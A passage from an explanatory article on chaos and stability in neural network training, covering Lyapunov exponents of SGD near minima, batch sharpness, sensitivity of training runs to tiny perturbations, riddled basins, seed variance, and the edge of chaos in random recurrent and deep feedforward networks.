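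A negative exponent guarantees convergence only with positive probability, because an unlucky series of draws can move the run far from the minimum before the average contraction brings it closer. If the run starts close enough to the minimum, its distance to the surface after n steps is at most Cγⁿ times the starting distance, for some γ below 1. But C depends on the draws and can be arbitrarily large, so how close the run must start also depends on the draws.

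For the unstable case, Chemnitz and Engel use a function that is roughly the distance to the surface raised to a small negative power, so it grows without limit near the surface. When λ > 0, the expected value of this function shrinks by a constant factor at each step while the run stays nearby. This would be impossible if the run had a positive probability of staying forever, so it leaves with probability 1.

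The theorem does not cover our one-weight example, because it requires the two gradients to be independent and ours point in the same direction. Chemnitz and Engel use a similar example, with factors of ⅓ and 2, to suggest that their setting also has minima with a negative exponent and a growing mean square.

They expect the proof to extend to larger minibatches with minor changes, but not easily to classification with cross-entropy. That loss never reaches exactly zero at finite weights, so there is no surface of perfect fits. The proof therefore doesn't cover the usual way of training image classifiers and language models.

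The theorem is also about where a run can end, whereas the exponents measured on MNIST and CIFAR-10 describe the path it takes. A run can diverge from nearby runs early in training and still converge to a minimum with λ < 0. Chemnitz and Engel suggest tracking λ during training, as others have tracked sharpness, and leave this as an open problem. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise warns that using this exponent except near a minimum is far from trivial.

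### Which curvature settles near 2/η?

In full-batch training, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. With minibatches, it usually levels off at a lower value, which decreases with batch size. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* found no evidence that SGD stays throughout training at the limit given by the mean-square condition of Wu et al., which had been a natural candidate for the new limit.

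Andreyev and Beneventano identify a different quantity that does settle near 2/η, whatever the batch size. They call it Batch Sharpness:

E[gᵀH_B g] / E[‖g‖²]

Here g and H_B are the gradient and Hessian of the loss on minibatch B, and E is the average over minibatches. The quantity is the average curvature of a minibatch's loss along its own gradient, with more weight on minibatches that have large gradients. The state in which it hovers near 2/η is called the edge of stochastic stability.

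They measured it while training three kinds of network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error: a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer residual network. They found the same behaviour on 32,000 images and on a dataset of photographed house numbers.

A curvature measure can stay near 2/η even when training is not at a limit. Andreyev and Beneventano show that a similar ratio, computed from the full-batch Hessian and gradient, settles near 2/η whenever sampling noise keeps a run moving around a minimum, however flat the minimum is. To test whether Batch Sharpness marks a limit, they therefore changed the learning rate or batch size during training. When they raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size after Batch Sharpness had reached 2/η, the loss spiked, and Batch Sharpness then settled at 2/η for the current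 learning rate. The full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new threshold, so if it had been the limit, raising the learning rate should not have caused a spike. Lowering the learning rate started a new phase of rising sharpness.

This is good evidence that Batch Sharpness tracks a real limit in these networks, but Batch Sharpness does not show where the Lyapunov exponent changes sign. Andreyev and Beneventano prove that the mean square of the minibatch gradients grows exponentially when Batch Sharpness is sufficiently far above 2/η. The mean square can grow even when the exponent is negative. In our example, Batch Sharpness is (0.9³ + 3.3³)/(0.9² + 3.3²), or about 3.13, which is well above 2/η = 2, yet the exponent is −0.73.

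Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain why the full-batch sharpness settles lower. In full-batch self-stabilisation, the oscillation that lowers the sharpness dies out below 2/η. Gradient noise keeps it going, so the downward push continues and balances progressive sharpening at a lower level. In the notation of the two self-stabilisation rules from the previous section, the sharpness settles below 2/η by about

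ηβσ²/(2α)

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction. (Liao and colleagues define β as twice as large, so they have 4α in the denominator.) Smaller batches have noisier gradients and therefore a larger gap. The formula agreed well with their measurements on CIFAR-10.

In this model, sampling also lowers the exponent along the sharpest direction. If the sharpness settles 10% below 2/η, each step multiplies a difference along that direction by −0.8, so the exponent is about −0.22, compared with roughly zero under full-batch descent. But the model leaves out differences in curvature between minibatches, which could raise or lower the exponent.

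Those differences may matter a great deal. When Andreyev and Beneventano replaced minibatches with full-batch gradients plus Gaussian noise, the sharpness no longer settled well below 2/η. It settled that low only when the noise randomly reweighted the training examples, which changes the Hessian as well as the gradient. Gradient noise alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lower sharpness, unless the Gaussian noise was too weak along the sharpest direction.

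Momentum also changes the level at which Batch Sharpness settles. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) find that at the common momentum of 0.9, this level is near 0.2/η for small batches and near 3.8/η for large ones. Much practical training on CIFAR-10 uses batch sizes in between, where no simple formula applies.

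### Stability and test error

The stability of a minimum does not directly measure its test error. Chemnitz and Engel show that λ depends only on the learning rate and the inner products gᵢ·gⱼ between the gradients for the training examples. Two networks could have the same inner products, and therefore the same exponent, but give different answers on new inputs.

The exponent may still be indirectly linked to generalisation. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) proves that the curvatures in all directions add up to at most 2/η at any minimum that is linearly stable for SGD. For the particular models it studies, this bound is enough to guarantee good generalisation. However, the paper uses mean-square stability, so the guarantee would not automatically cover a minimum that only has a negative exponent.

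Wu and his co-authors trained a network on 1,000 images of clothing with full-batch gradient descent, then switched to SGD at the same learning rate. As they had predicted, SGD left the minimum, which was too uneven to be mean-square stable for batches of one or four. Test accuracy rose slightly, from 80.04% to 80.73% with batches of one and to 80.40% with batches of four. Full-batch descent at three times the learning rate also left the minimum and reached 80.26%, so some of the gain does not require sampling.

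The exponent can even be negative at a point that training should leave. Ziyin and colleagues study saddle points where the gradient noise vanishes, which are common in neural networks because of symmetries such as swapping two hidden units. At a point where the two examples have curvatures 0.9 and −1.1, the loss curves downward on average, so full-batch descent moves away at any learning rate. SGD also moves away at learning rates below about 0.2, but between 0.2 and 1.53 its exponent is negative and it converges to the point. In a real network, converging to such a saddle can leave some hidden units redundant, so that the network behaves like a smaller one.

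## If tiny changes alter a training run, do they alter what the network learns?

Changing a single weight by the smallest possible amount at the start of training usually changes the trained network's answers on some test examples but barely changes its test accuracy. This happens in ordinary minibatch training as well as in full-batch training at the large learning rates where researchers have measured strongly positive exponents.

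In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer residual network, a standard design for classifying images, on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs with every source of randomness fixed. They then repeated the run after changing one weight in the first layer by a single bit, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The accuracies of the two networks differed by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, but by the end of training they were 90.0% and 90.12%.

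To measure the typical effect, they trained many networks, each with a one-bit change to a different random weight. They compared these with networks in which they varied every source of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the data, any random changes to the images and the software's rounding errors. The table includes ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

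| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90.0% | 71.9% | 99.14% |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, one-bit change | 0.21 points | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy, all randomness | 0.26 points | 0.10 | 0.046 |
| Predictions on which two networks differ, one-bit change | 10.6% | 20.6% | 0.30% |
| Predictions on which two networks differ, all randomness | 10.7% | 20.7% | 0.56% |

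On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, changing one bit had almost as much effect as all the sources of randomness combined. But in a linear classifier, whose loss has no negative curvature, a one-bit change barely altered the path through training and changed none of the test predictions. Adding one hidden layer brought the variation back.

### Sensitivity fades soon after the start

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how this sensitivity changes during training. They trained a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, with minibatches of 128 images and a peak learning rate of 0.1. At a chosen step they copied the network, perturbed the copy once, and continued training both on the same minibatches. They perturbed the copy either along the gradient of one extra minibatch or in a random direction, by 0.01% to 10% of the overall size of the weights at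 initialisation.

They compared the two finished networks in four ways:

- The Euclidean distance between their weights.
- The loss barrier, which is how far the training loss rises along the straight line from one set of weights to the other. If there is no barrier, the two networks probably lie in the same valley of the loss.
- The loss barrier after matching neurons. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, so they first reordered one network's units to resemble the other's as closely as possible.
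- The similarity of their activations, the outputs of the last hidden block on the same images. They express this as an angle, which is zero for equivalent activations and 90 degrees for unrelated ones.

At the first step, perturbing the weights by 0.01% or changing a single weight reliably produced a large barrier. The same perturbations produced much lower barriers when applied after about 125 steps (0.5% of training). Halfway through, only perturbations of about 10% left any barrier. A falling learning rate cannot explain the early drop in sensitivity, because the learning rate was rising for the first 500 steps.

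Matching neurons did not lower the barriers, so the networks probably differed by more than the order of their neurons, although a better matching method might still remove the barriers. The activations also differed more after earlier and larger perturbations. When Kwok and colleagues averaged the outputs of the original and perturbed networks, accuracy improved more for pairs with less similar activations, whereas averaging two copies of the same function would not improve it at all.

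Neither the distance nor the barrier grew exponentially over the course of training, which seems to conflict with the exponents measured on MNIST. However, the curves for perturbations of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable. If the differences had still been growing exponentially from their starting sizes, larger perturbations would have produced proportionally larger differences. A short exponential phase early in training, followed by slow drift, would fit both sets of results, but Kwok and colleagues did not measure a Lyapunov exponent directly.

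Networks were less sensitive when they were wider and shallower, or when the learning rate rose over a longer period. Making both changes still did not remove the barriers caused by perturbing the starting weights. The effects of batch size and weight decay are less clear, because their stated direction differs between the paper's main text and its appendix.

Summers and Dinneen found that the effect faded much less. They kept runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let the randomness differ, yet the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the runs differed from the start. Their runs received different randomness at every later step, whereas Kwok and colleagues perturbed each copy only once. The studies also used different measures, and two networks with no barrier between them can still disagree about individual images.

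### Does training need the chaotic directions?

Herrmann, Granz and Landgraf tried to remove the sensitivity to see how performance would change. In *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD*, they call a direction locally chaotic if a single training step stretches small differences along it, which happens when its curvature is above 2/η or below zero. Their modified optimiser computes the full Hessian at every step and removes the part of the update that lies along locally chaotic directions. Computing the full Hessian is practical only for small networks, so they used one with 20 hidden units and a small convolutional network, both trained on low-resolution images of handwritten digits and clothing.

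With the modified optimiser, training and validation accuracy both levelled off well below what ordinary SGD reached. When Herrmann and colleagues switched the modification on after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps, learning slowed from that point. The curvature hardly ever exceeded 2/η, so nearly all the deleted directions had negative curvature. They conclude that chaos is inherent in SGD and that removing it harms performance.

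Along a direction where the loss curves downward, however, the stretching that separates neighbouring runs also lowers their loss. The modification deletes such directions and stops both effects, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of sensitivity from the benefit of lowering the loss.

By contrast, deleting every direction of positive curvature from the gradient had only a small effect, even though the gradient overlaps more with those directions. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the network can still improve a lot along directions of negative curvature, while along directions of positive curvature the weights are already near a minimum. If so, the directions of negative curvature mattered because they led to improvement, and the separation of neighbouring runs was a side effect.

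A thought experiment supports this reading. If we record every weight update in an ordinary run and apply the same updates to a copy whose weights start 10⁻⁸ away, the copy stays 10⁻⁸ away throughout and finishes with practically the same loss. Reaching a low loss therefore does not require nearby runs to separate. Gradient descent separates them because it recomputes the gradient from each run's own weights.

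It is also unclear whether the modified optimiser is entirely free of chaos. Herrmann and colleagues derive a guarantee that runs cannot separate exponentially, but their formula for the Jacobian leaves out how the deleted directions change with the weights.

### Unpredictable paths and unpredictable destinations

Chaos makes a run's path hard to predict, but not necessarily where it ends up. In the double well, for example, a chaotic run can stay in one well forever. The outcome can also be hard to predict when runs do settle. In matrix factorisation, tiny differences can determine which minimum a run settles into.

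*Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) proposes that neural networks have riddled basins of attraction, which make it extremely hard to predict where training will end up. The basin of attraction of a destination is the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. A basin is riddled if every neighbourhood of every point in it, however small, contains a positive volume of starting points that lead elsewhere. An ordinary fractal boundary, like the one between successful training and divergence, is less severe, because any point off the boundary has a small enough neighbourhood in which every starting point leads to the same outcome.

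Their minimal model has two hidden units and four weights:

f(x) = ½[b₁ tanh(√2 a₁x) + b₂ tanh(√2 a₂x)]

They train it by full-batch gradient descent on eight random data points. If the two units ever have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical. The settings with a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂ therefore form a plane that training cannot leave. The settings with a₁ = −a₂ and b₁ = −b₂ form another such plane.

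At a learning rate of 2.7, the largest exponent for differences within the first plane is 0.119 per step, so the motion there is chaotic. For differences perpendicular to the plane it is −0.019, so nearby runs approach the plane on average. However, the perpendicular exponent was positive in 28.9% of 32-step windows and 0.7% of 512-step windows. If it stays positive for long enough, a run moves away from the plane again and may then end up in the other plane or diverge. The chaotic motion repeatedly passes close to places where this can happen, so starting points whose runs escape are scattered throughout the basin.

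To measure how much this limits prediction, Ly and Gong trained 10,000 pairs of networks at each of many separations ε. The share of pairs that reach different destinations follows a power law,

share ∝ ε^φ

where φ is called the uncertainty exponent. (It is not a Lyapunov exponent.) With a smooth boundary φ is 1, so halving the separation halves the share. They found φ = 0.080, which means that ε must become nearly 6,000 times smaller to halve the share. Switching from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers, which are about 500 million times finer, would reduce it only fivefold. Extra precision does help, but very slowly.

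In this model, though, the two planes contain the same functions. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of both weights of one unit leaves its output unchanged and turns any network in one plane into a network in the other. It may be almost impossible to predict which plane a run will reach, but this has no effect on what the network can compute, and only divergence makes a real difference.

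### What changes in deeper networks?

Ly and Gong then trained about 500,000 deeper networks. Their main example was a 12-layer convolutional network with 12,036 weights, trained on MNIST with half of the training labels deliberately wrong. During training, the weights of some hidden units shrink towards zero, and they identify a run's destination by which units vanish. Runs from one grid of 255 × 255 starting points reached 1,772 different destinations.

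The uncertainty exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude of initial separation. Even when two starts differed only by one-bit changes, they reached different destinations 47.7% of the time. The resulting networks disagreed on about 2.9% of their predictions, however small the initial separation. Test accuracy across the grid was still 97.6 ± 0.5%, except in runs where all the weights shrank towards zero, which did no better than guessing.

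Riddled basins should give an uncertainty exponent near zero, but transient chaos could too. These networks trained for about 14,000 steps, over which a Lyapunov exponent of only 0.002 per step would multiply a difference by more than a trillion. That is enough for the smallest perturbation in the experiment to grow beyond the initial size of the largest. All the perturbations would then have similar effects, even if the basin boundaries were smooth at some scale too fine to test. Ly and Gong describe the results for deep networks as consistent with riddling, but prove the conditions for it only in simpler settings.

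They also took BERT, a language model from 2018 that had already been trained, and trained it further (fine-tuned it) to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. At a learning rate close to the best, networks from nearly identical starts disagreed on 27% of reviews. At a rate 500 times lower, they disagreed on 0.1% but learned less. When two networks disagree on a two-way choice, exactly one of them is wrong, so 27% disagreement means the pairs averaged at most 86.5% accuracy across all the reviews. This is less reassuring than the MNIST case, because we cannot assume that all these networks were equally good.

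### Why different answers can give the same accuracy

A network's accuracy on a test set depends partly on luck with the particular examples in it. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, estimated how much of the variation between runs is luck by training a nine-layer residual network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and the best run was 1.4 points better than the worst. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points above average on the other.

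The networks' errors on different images are almost independent of each other. For example, 36.2% of the runs classified one particular image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these events were independent, 21.97% of the runs would get both right, and in fact 21.83% did. With fully independent errors, the variance of accuracy on a test set of n images would be

(1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

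where pᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong. For CIFAR-10, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, almost as large as the observed 0.149. Subtracting one variance from the other leaves the variation in accuracy that would remain on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan estimates its standard deviation at 0.033 points.

Jiang and colleagues showed that two networks disagree, on average, exactly as often as a single network makes a mistake, provided that among the images that 30% of networks label "cat", 30% are cats, and that the same holds for every class and percentage. Jordan gives a simpler proof. The result fits the CIFAR-10 networks of Summers and Dinneen well, with 10% errors and about 10.6% disagreement, but fits their ImageNet networks less well, with 28% errors and about 21% disagreement.

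Ly and Gong found that, among configurations sensitive to tiny changes, those with more disagreement had higher test error. If disagreement roughly equals the error rate, harder tasks and weaker networks will produce more of both without either causing the other, so the correlation doesn't show that irreproducible training makes networks generalise worse.

Jordan also found cases where some runs produced better networks than others. After only four epochs, the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was about 0.52 points. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. Networks that seem equally accurate on familiar data can therefore differ more on unfamiliar data.

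The learning rate also affects how much runs vary. In Jordan's tests, with 1,000 runs at each rate, a learning rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the smallest variation. Doubling it raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but this implied a fivefold increase in the variance of true accuracy. Jordan conjectures that the best learning rate is generally the highest one at which runs do not yet differ much in quality. This limit is different from the onset of sensitivity, since one-bit changes can alter a network's predictions without altering its quality.

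### Language models

Recent work on language models mostly changes the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) analysed 50 training runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of the 410-million-weight runs were outliers in accuracy, and only these two had spikes in the loss.

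Average scores are similarly stable in somewhat larger models, though scores on single tests vary more. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a model with 3 billion weights, trained from three different seeds, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tests, while its scores on a grammar test spanned 1.6 points. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports an experiment that repeated only the last 10% of training, each time on different data. The three average scores were between 55.5 and 55.7, but scores on a common-sense test ranged from 63.1 to 64.8.

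Scores on a single test can vary much more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in test accuracy between seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, even with the training data in the same order. Some of this variation may be chance, because the test has a limited number of questions, and Jordan's method could be used to estimate how much.

Fine-tuning is less reproducible. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and estimated that the standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the three most variable tasks highlighted had standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 points over five seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed produced about twice as much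 variation as the ±3.4-point sampling error of a 1,000-question test.

These results show how much language-model runs can vary, but a new seed is a much bigger change than one bit. Kwok and colleagues' perturbation experiments come closer to measuring sensitivity. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, from several stages of the models' original training. Earlier and larger perturbations again produced higher barriers. Surprisingly, longer original training sometimes made fine-tuning more sensitive.

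### How far apart can equally accurate networks be?

In principle, two equally accurate networks can have weights that are arbitrarily far apart. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the network's function the same. Distance in weights is therefore a poor guide to whether two networks behave differently.

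Real training runs can also end far apart with little or no loss barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues took a 50-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. After perturbations of 0.001% to 1%, the final weights were 38 to 41 units apart, but the loss barrier was 0.00. Making a perturbation early in fine-tuning 1,000 times larger increased the final distance by less than 3%. When they swapped the two datasets, the weights ended up 59 to 71 units apart, with barriers of at most 0.01. In fine-tuned BERT models, distance and barrier were almost unrelated on some tasks.

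In the small networks that Herrmann and colleagues trained, the finite-time exponents started above zero and fell towards it during training, but the distance between neighbouring runs kept growing slowly after accuracy had levelled off. After t steps, this distance was roughly √(αt² + βt), where α describes a steady drift and β a random walk. Initial perturbations of up to about 7.5 units left performance much the same, even though that is more than the typical distance of 6.4 units between two independently initialised networks.

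Average test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% across all the settings that Kwok and colleagues tested for their small residual networks on CIFAR-10. Two runs can therefore end up as far apart as unrelated networks, with a large loss barrier between them and different answers for a tenth of the test images, and still be equally accurate. Their separation does not by itself make either run generalise better or worse, though a Lyapunov exponent might still help to predict accuracy across different learning rates or architectures.

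## Where is the edge of chaos in the signals of recurrent and feedforward networks?

In a large random recurrent network with tanh units and no input, signals become chaotic when the coupling strength g passes 1. In a feedforward network with random weights, they become chaotic when a growth factor per layer, χ₁, passes 1. Both results concern the network map with fixed weights, so no learning rate is involved. They matter for training because gradients travel back through the same layers or time steps and shrink or grow at the same rates as the signals.

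### A random recurrent network

The standard example is a model that the physicists Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers published in 1988. It has N units, and the state xᵢ of each one changes according to

τ dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ tanh(xⱼ)

The leak term −xᵢ makes the unit's state decay over a time τ if the unit receives no input from the others. The connections Jᵢⱼ are random, with mean zero and standard deviation g/√N.

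If every unit is at zero, the network stays there. Close to zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, so a small disturbance grows or shrinks at rates set by the eigenvalues of J. In a large network, these eigenvalues fill a disk of radius g, and the largest growth rate is (g − 1)/τ. Disturbances shrink when g is below 1, but when g is above 1 they grow until the tanh function limits them, and in the limit of infinitely many units the activity is chaotic.

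The largest Lyapunov exponent, in units of 1/τ, is g − 1 below the transition and about ½(g − 1)² just above it. At g = 0.8 it is −0.2, but at g = 1.2 it is only about 0.02, so a small difference between two states takes about 35τ to double. The activity also changes slowly near the transition, with a correlation time of √3τ/(g − 1), or about 9τ at g = 1.2.

The exponent does not always rise gradually from zero. Pazó (2024), in *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network*, replaced tanh with other functions that level off at both ends. Whenever the function's slope has a local minimum at zero, so that units respond more steeply to moderate signals than to weak ones, the transition is abrupt, and the network can go straight from silence to well-developed chaos.

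### How many directions are unstable?

In *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) computed all the Lyapunov exponents of the 1988 model numerically. When they plotted each exponent against its rank divided by the number of neurons, networks of different sizes gave the same curve. Doubling the size of a large network therefore doubles the number of unstable directions.

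The attractor still has few dimensions relative to the size of the network. Its dimension, estimated from the exponents, never exceeded 10% of N, or 100 dimensions for 1,000 units. When no unit connects to itself, the average of all the exponents depends only on the leak and is −1/τ whatever the coupling. Even a strongly chaotic network therefore contracts most small disturbances.

In a version of the model that updates in discrete steps and has no leak, the largest exponent kept rising with g, while the number of positive exponents, and so of unstable directions, eventually fell. At strong coupling most units sit on the flat parts of the tanh curve, where they barely respond to small changes.

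The 1988 paper had named the calculation of the full spectrum as an open problem. Clark solved it in October 2026 for networks with infinitely many units. The derivation has three parts:

1. Multiply the Jacobian at every step by a constant that lowers all the exponents by s. The directions that now shrink are those whose original exponent was below s.
2. Count these directions through the network's response to small pushes. Clark looks for the smallest disturbance that fits the pushes at all times, past and future. The shrinking part of each push then travels forwards in time and the growing part backwards, which separates the two.
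3. Add one unit to a very large network and require it to behave like all the others. This reduces the problem to equations for a single unit, which a computer can solve.

The results agree closely with simulations of 4,096 units. The derivation assumes that two limits can be exchanged, which still needs a rigorous justification. Clark had thought the problem intractable until GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, produced a first derivation after working on its own for 100 minutes. Clark then found a more transparent derivation with help from GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Clark also suggests computing the Lyapunov spectrum of a network's weights as they change during learning.

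For training, the most useful feature of the spectrum is the number of exponents close to zero, and there are few of these at the edge of chaos. In the silent, leak-free network, the fraction of exponents below s is e^(2s)/g². At g = 1, only 9.5% of them lie above −0.05. A signal along a direction with exponent −0.05 shrinks to 14% of its size in 40 steps, and signals along the other 90.5% of directions shrink faster. A network at the edge therefore preserves information for a long time in only a small share of its directions.

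### Memory and computation near the transition

Reservoir computing can be used to test whether this edge helps computation. The random network, called the reservoir, keeps its initial weights, and only a simple readout is trained to compute the answer from the network's state. In 2004, Bertschinger and Natschläger did this with random networks of on–off units driven by a changing input. They calculated where the driven networks became chaotic and found that only networks near that boundary could perform complex computations on the recent input.

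This supports Langton's idea more directly than the cellular automata did, because nothing in the reservoir adapts to the task. There is also a simple reason to expect this result. A strongly ordered network forgets its input within a few steps, while a chaotic one amplifies differences from the distant past, which makes recent inputs hard to recover from its state. Near the transition, the effects of older inputs last without obscuring those of newer ones.

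Engelken and colleagues cite several studies that place the favourable range slightly on the chaotic side of the transition. This may be partly because the exponent is asymmetric, so an isolated network has an exponent much closer to zero at g = 1.2 than at g = 0.8. The best setting also depends on the task. Recalling an input from 40 steps ago requires slow forgetting, but responding to the latest input does not, and a network that retains old inputs may do worse at the second task.

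A fluctuating input pushes units towards the flat parts of the tanh curve, so the coupling has to be stronger before differences grow. A network with g = 1 is therefore at the edge of chaos only when it receives no input. Engelken and colleagues found that a fluctuating input can also greatly reduce both the attractor's dimension and the sum of the positive exponents.

### The growth factor of a feedforward network

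In a feedforward network, each layer has its own random weights. If hˡ is the list of inputs to the units in layer l, then

hˡ = Wˡφ(hˡ⁻¹) + bˡ

where φ is the activation function. The weights have variance σ_w²/N, with N the number of units per layer, and the biases b have variance σ_b².

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, analysed very wide networks of this kind. The mean squared value of h settles quickly, often within four layers, at a value q* that satisfies

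q* = σ_w² E[φ(√q* z)²] + σ_b²

where E is the average over a standard normal variable z. From then on, each layer multiplies the squared length of a small difference between two signals by

χ₁ = σ_w² E[φ′(√q* z)²]

on average, where φ′ is the slope of the activation function. Because χ₁ applies to squared lengths, the Lyapunov exponent per layer is ½ ln χ₁, the form given in *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026). The edge of chaos is at χ₁ = 1 under either convention. In narrow networks, typical differences grow more slowly than χ₁ suggests, because rare large values dominate an average of squares.

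When χ₁ is below 1, the network is in the ordered phase, where the signals from any two inputs grow more alike with depth until they are almost indistinguishable in the last layers. When χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, where the signals from two nearly identical inputs separate until they are about as different as those from any other pair. Poole and colleagues call this transient chaos because the signal leaves the network after a fixed number of layers.

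With tanh units and no biases, χ₁ reaches 1 at σ_w = 1, which matches the recurrent network's transition at g = 1. They match because the largest exponent of the leak-free recurrent network in the chaotic phase is ln(g√E[φ′²]), which equals ½ ln χ₁ with g in place of σ_w. Reusing the same connections at every step does not change this exponent when the network is very large.

Biases act like a constant input and push the edge to stronger weights. With σ_b² = 0.05, the two formulas above give a critical σ_w² of about 1.76, or σ_w ≈ 1.33. The same equations describe a leak-free recurrent network whose units each receive independent random input with variance 0.05. Even this fairly weak input moves the network's edge from g = 1 to g ≈ 1.33.

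### How deep can a trainable network be?

Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, turned this theory into a limit on depth. In the ordered phase, the remaining difference between two signals decays roughly as e^(−l/ξ) after l layers, with a depth scale of

ξ = 1/|ln χ₁|

At χ₁ = 0.9 the depth scale is about 9.5 layers, and at 0.99 it is about 100. It becomes infinite at χ₁ = 1, where differences decay more slowly than any exponential. In the chaotic phase, gradients explode on a scale of 1/|ln χ₁| layers. The similarity between signals approaches a fixed value on a different scale, which Schoenholz and colleagues compute from the slopes at that value.

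They trained networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with σ_w² between 1 and 4. Networks learned the training data when their depth was below about 6ξ, which is about 57 layers at χ₁ = 0.9. This rule held for both datasets, different training times and two optimisers. The factor of six is empirical, and they had no explanation for it. Their experiments tested whether networks could be trained at all, so they do not show where test accuracy is best.

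Dropout switches off random units during training, so two copies of the same input pass through different sets of units and no longer stay identical. This removes the critical point altogether. Dropping just 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers, however carefully the weights were chosen. In such a network, the size of the gradients can remain stable but the similarity between signals cannot. The trainable depth tracked the similarity, so stable gradients alone are not enough to make a very deep network trainable.

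### Why gradients grow or vanish with the signals

A small change v at the first layer becomes J_L ⋯ J₂J₁v at the last, where J_l is the Jacobian of layer l. In training, the chain rule gives the gradient of the loss at the first layer as the gradient at the last layer multiplied by the transpose of the same product. A matrix and its transpose have the same singular values, so gradients stretch or shrink by the same set of factors as signals.

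ReLU units make the arithmetic simple. The slope of a ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and each case occurs half the time, so χ₁ = σ_w²/2 and the critical variance is σ_w² = 2. Suppose a network has 50 layers:

- At σ_w² = 1.8, χ₁ is 0.9 and squared gradients shrink to 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005 of their size on the way back.
- At σ_w² = 2.2, χ₁ is 1.1 and squared gradients grow by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117.

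The gradients themselves change by the square roots of these factors, about 0.07 and 11. These changes are called vanishing and exploding gradients. At a learning rate that suits the late layers, the early ones hardly learn if gradients vanish and can become unstable if they explode. The effect compounds with depth, and over 200 layers the first factor, before taking the square root, falls to less than one part in a billion.

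Exploding gradients also connect the network map with the training map. For squared error, much of the curvature of the loss comes from squared gradients of the network's output. If these squared gradients are around 100 times larger in the early layers, the sharpness at the start of training can be around 100 times larger too, and keeping it below the limit of 2/η then requires a learning rate about 100 times smaller. Moving the network map into its chaotic phase can therefore make the training map unstable at a learning rate that was previously safe.

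For ReLU networks, though, "chaotic phase" is a misleading name for σ_w² > 2. Without biases, doubling the input to a ReLU network doubles its output, so σ_w changes the length of the signals but not the angles between them. Above σ_w² = 2, both the signals and their differences grow without limit, much as they do under the rule x → 2x, which is not chaotic. The angle between any two inputs slowly shrinks with depth at every σ_w, and two perpendicular inputs are only about 9 degrees apart after 50 layers. Schoenholz and colleagues say that their framework does not cover ReLU units, because q* need not exist.

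### Pushing the exponents towards zero

In a recurrent network, the corresponding product of Jacobians runs over time steps. To learn that an output depends on an input 70 steps earlier, the network needs a gradient that has passed through 70 Jacobians. With an exponent of −0.1 per step, that gradient shrinks to e⁻⁷, or about 0.09%, of its original size.

Engelken (2023), in *Gradient Flossing*, proposed training the exponents themselves. The method computes the k largest exponents with the QR algorithm and then adjusts the weights by gradient descent to reduce

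λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₖ²

Flossing can run before training on the task or in short episodes during it. Engelken tested networks of 80 tanh units with no flossing, with flossing only before training, and with flossing both before and during training.

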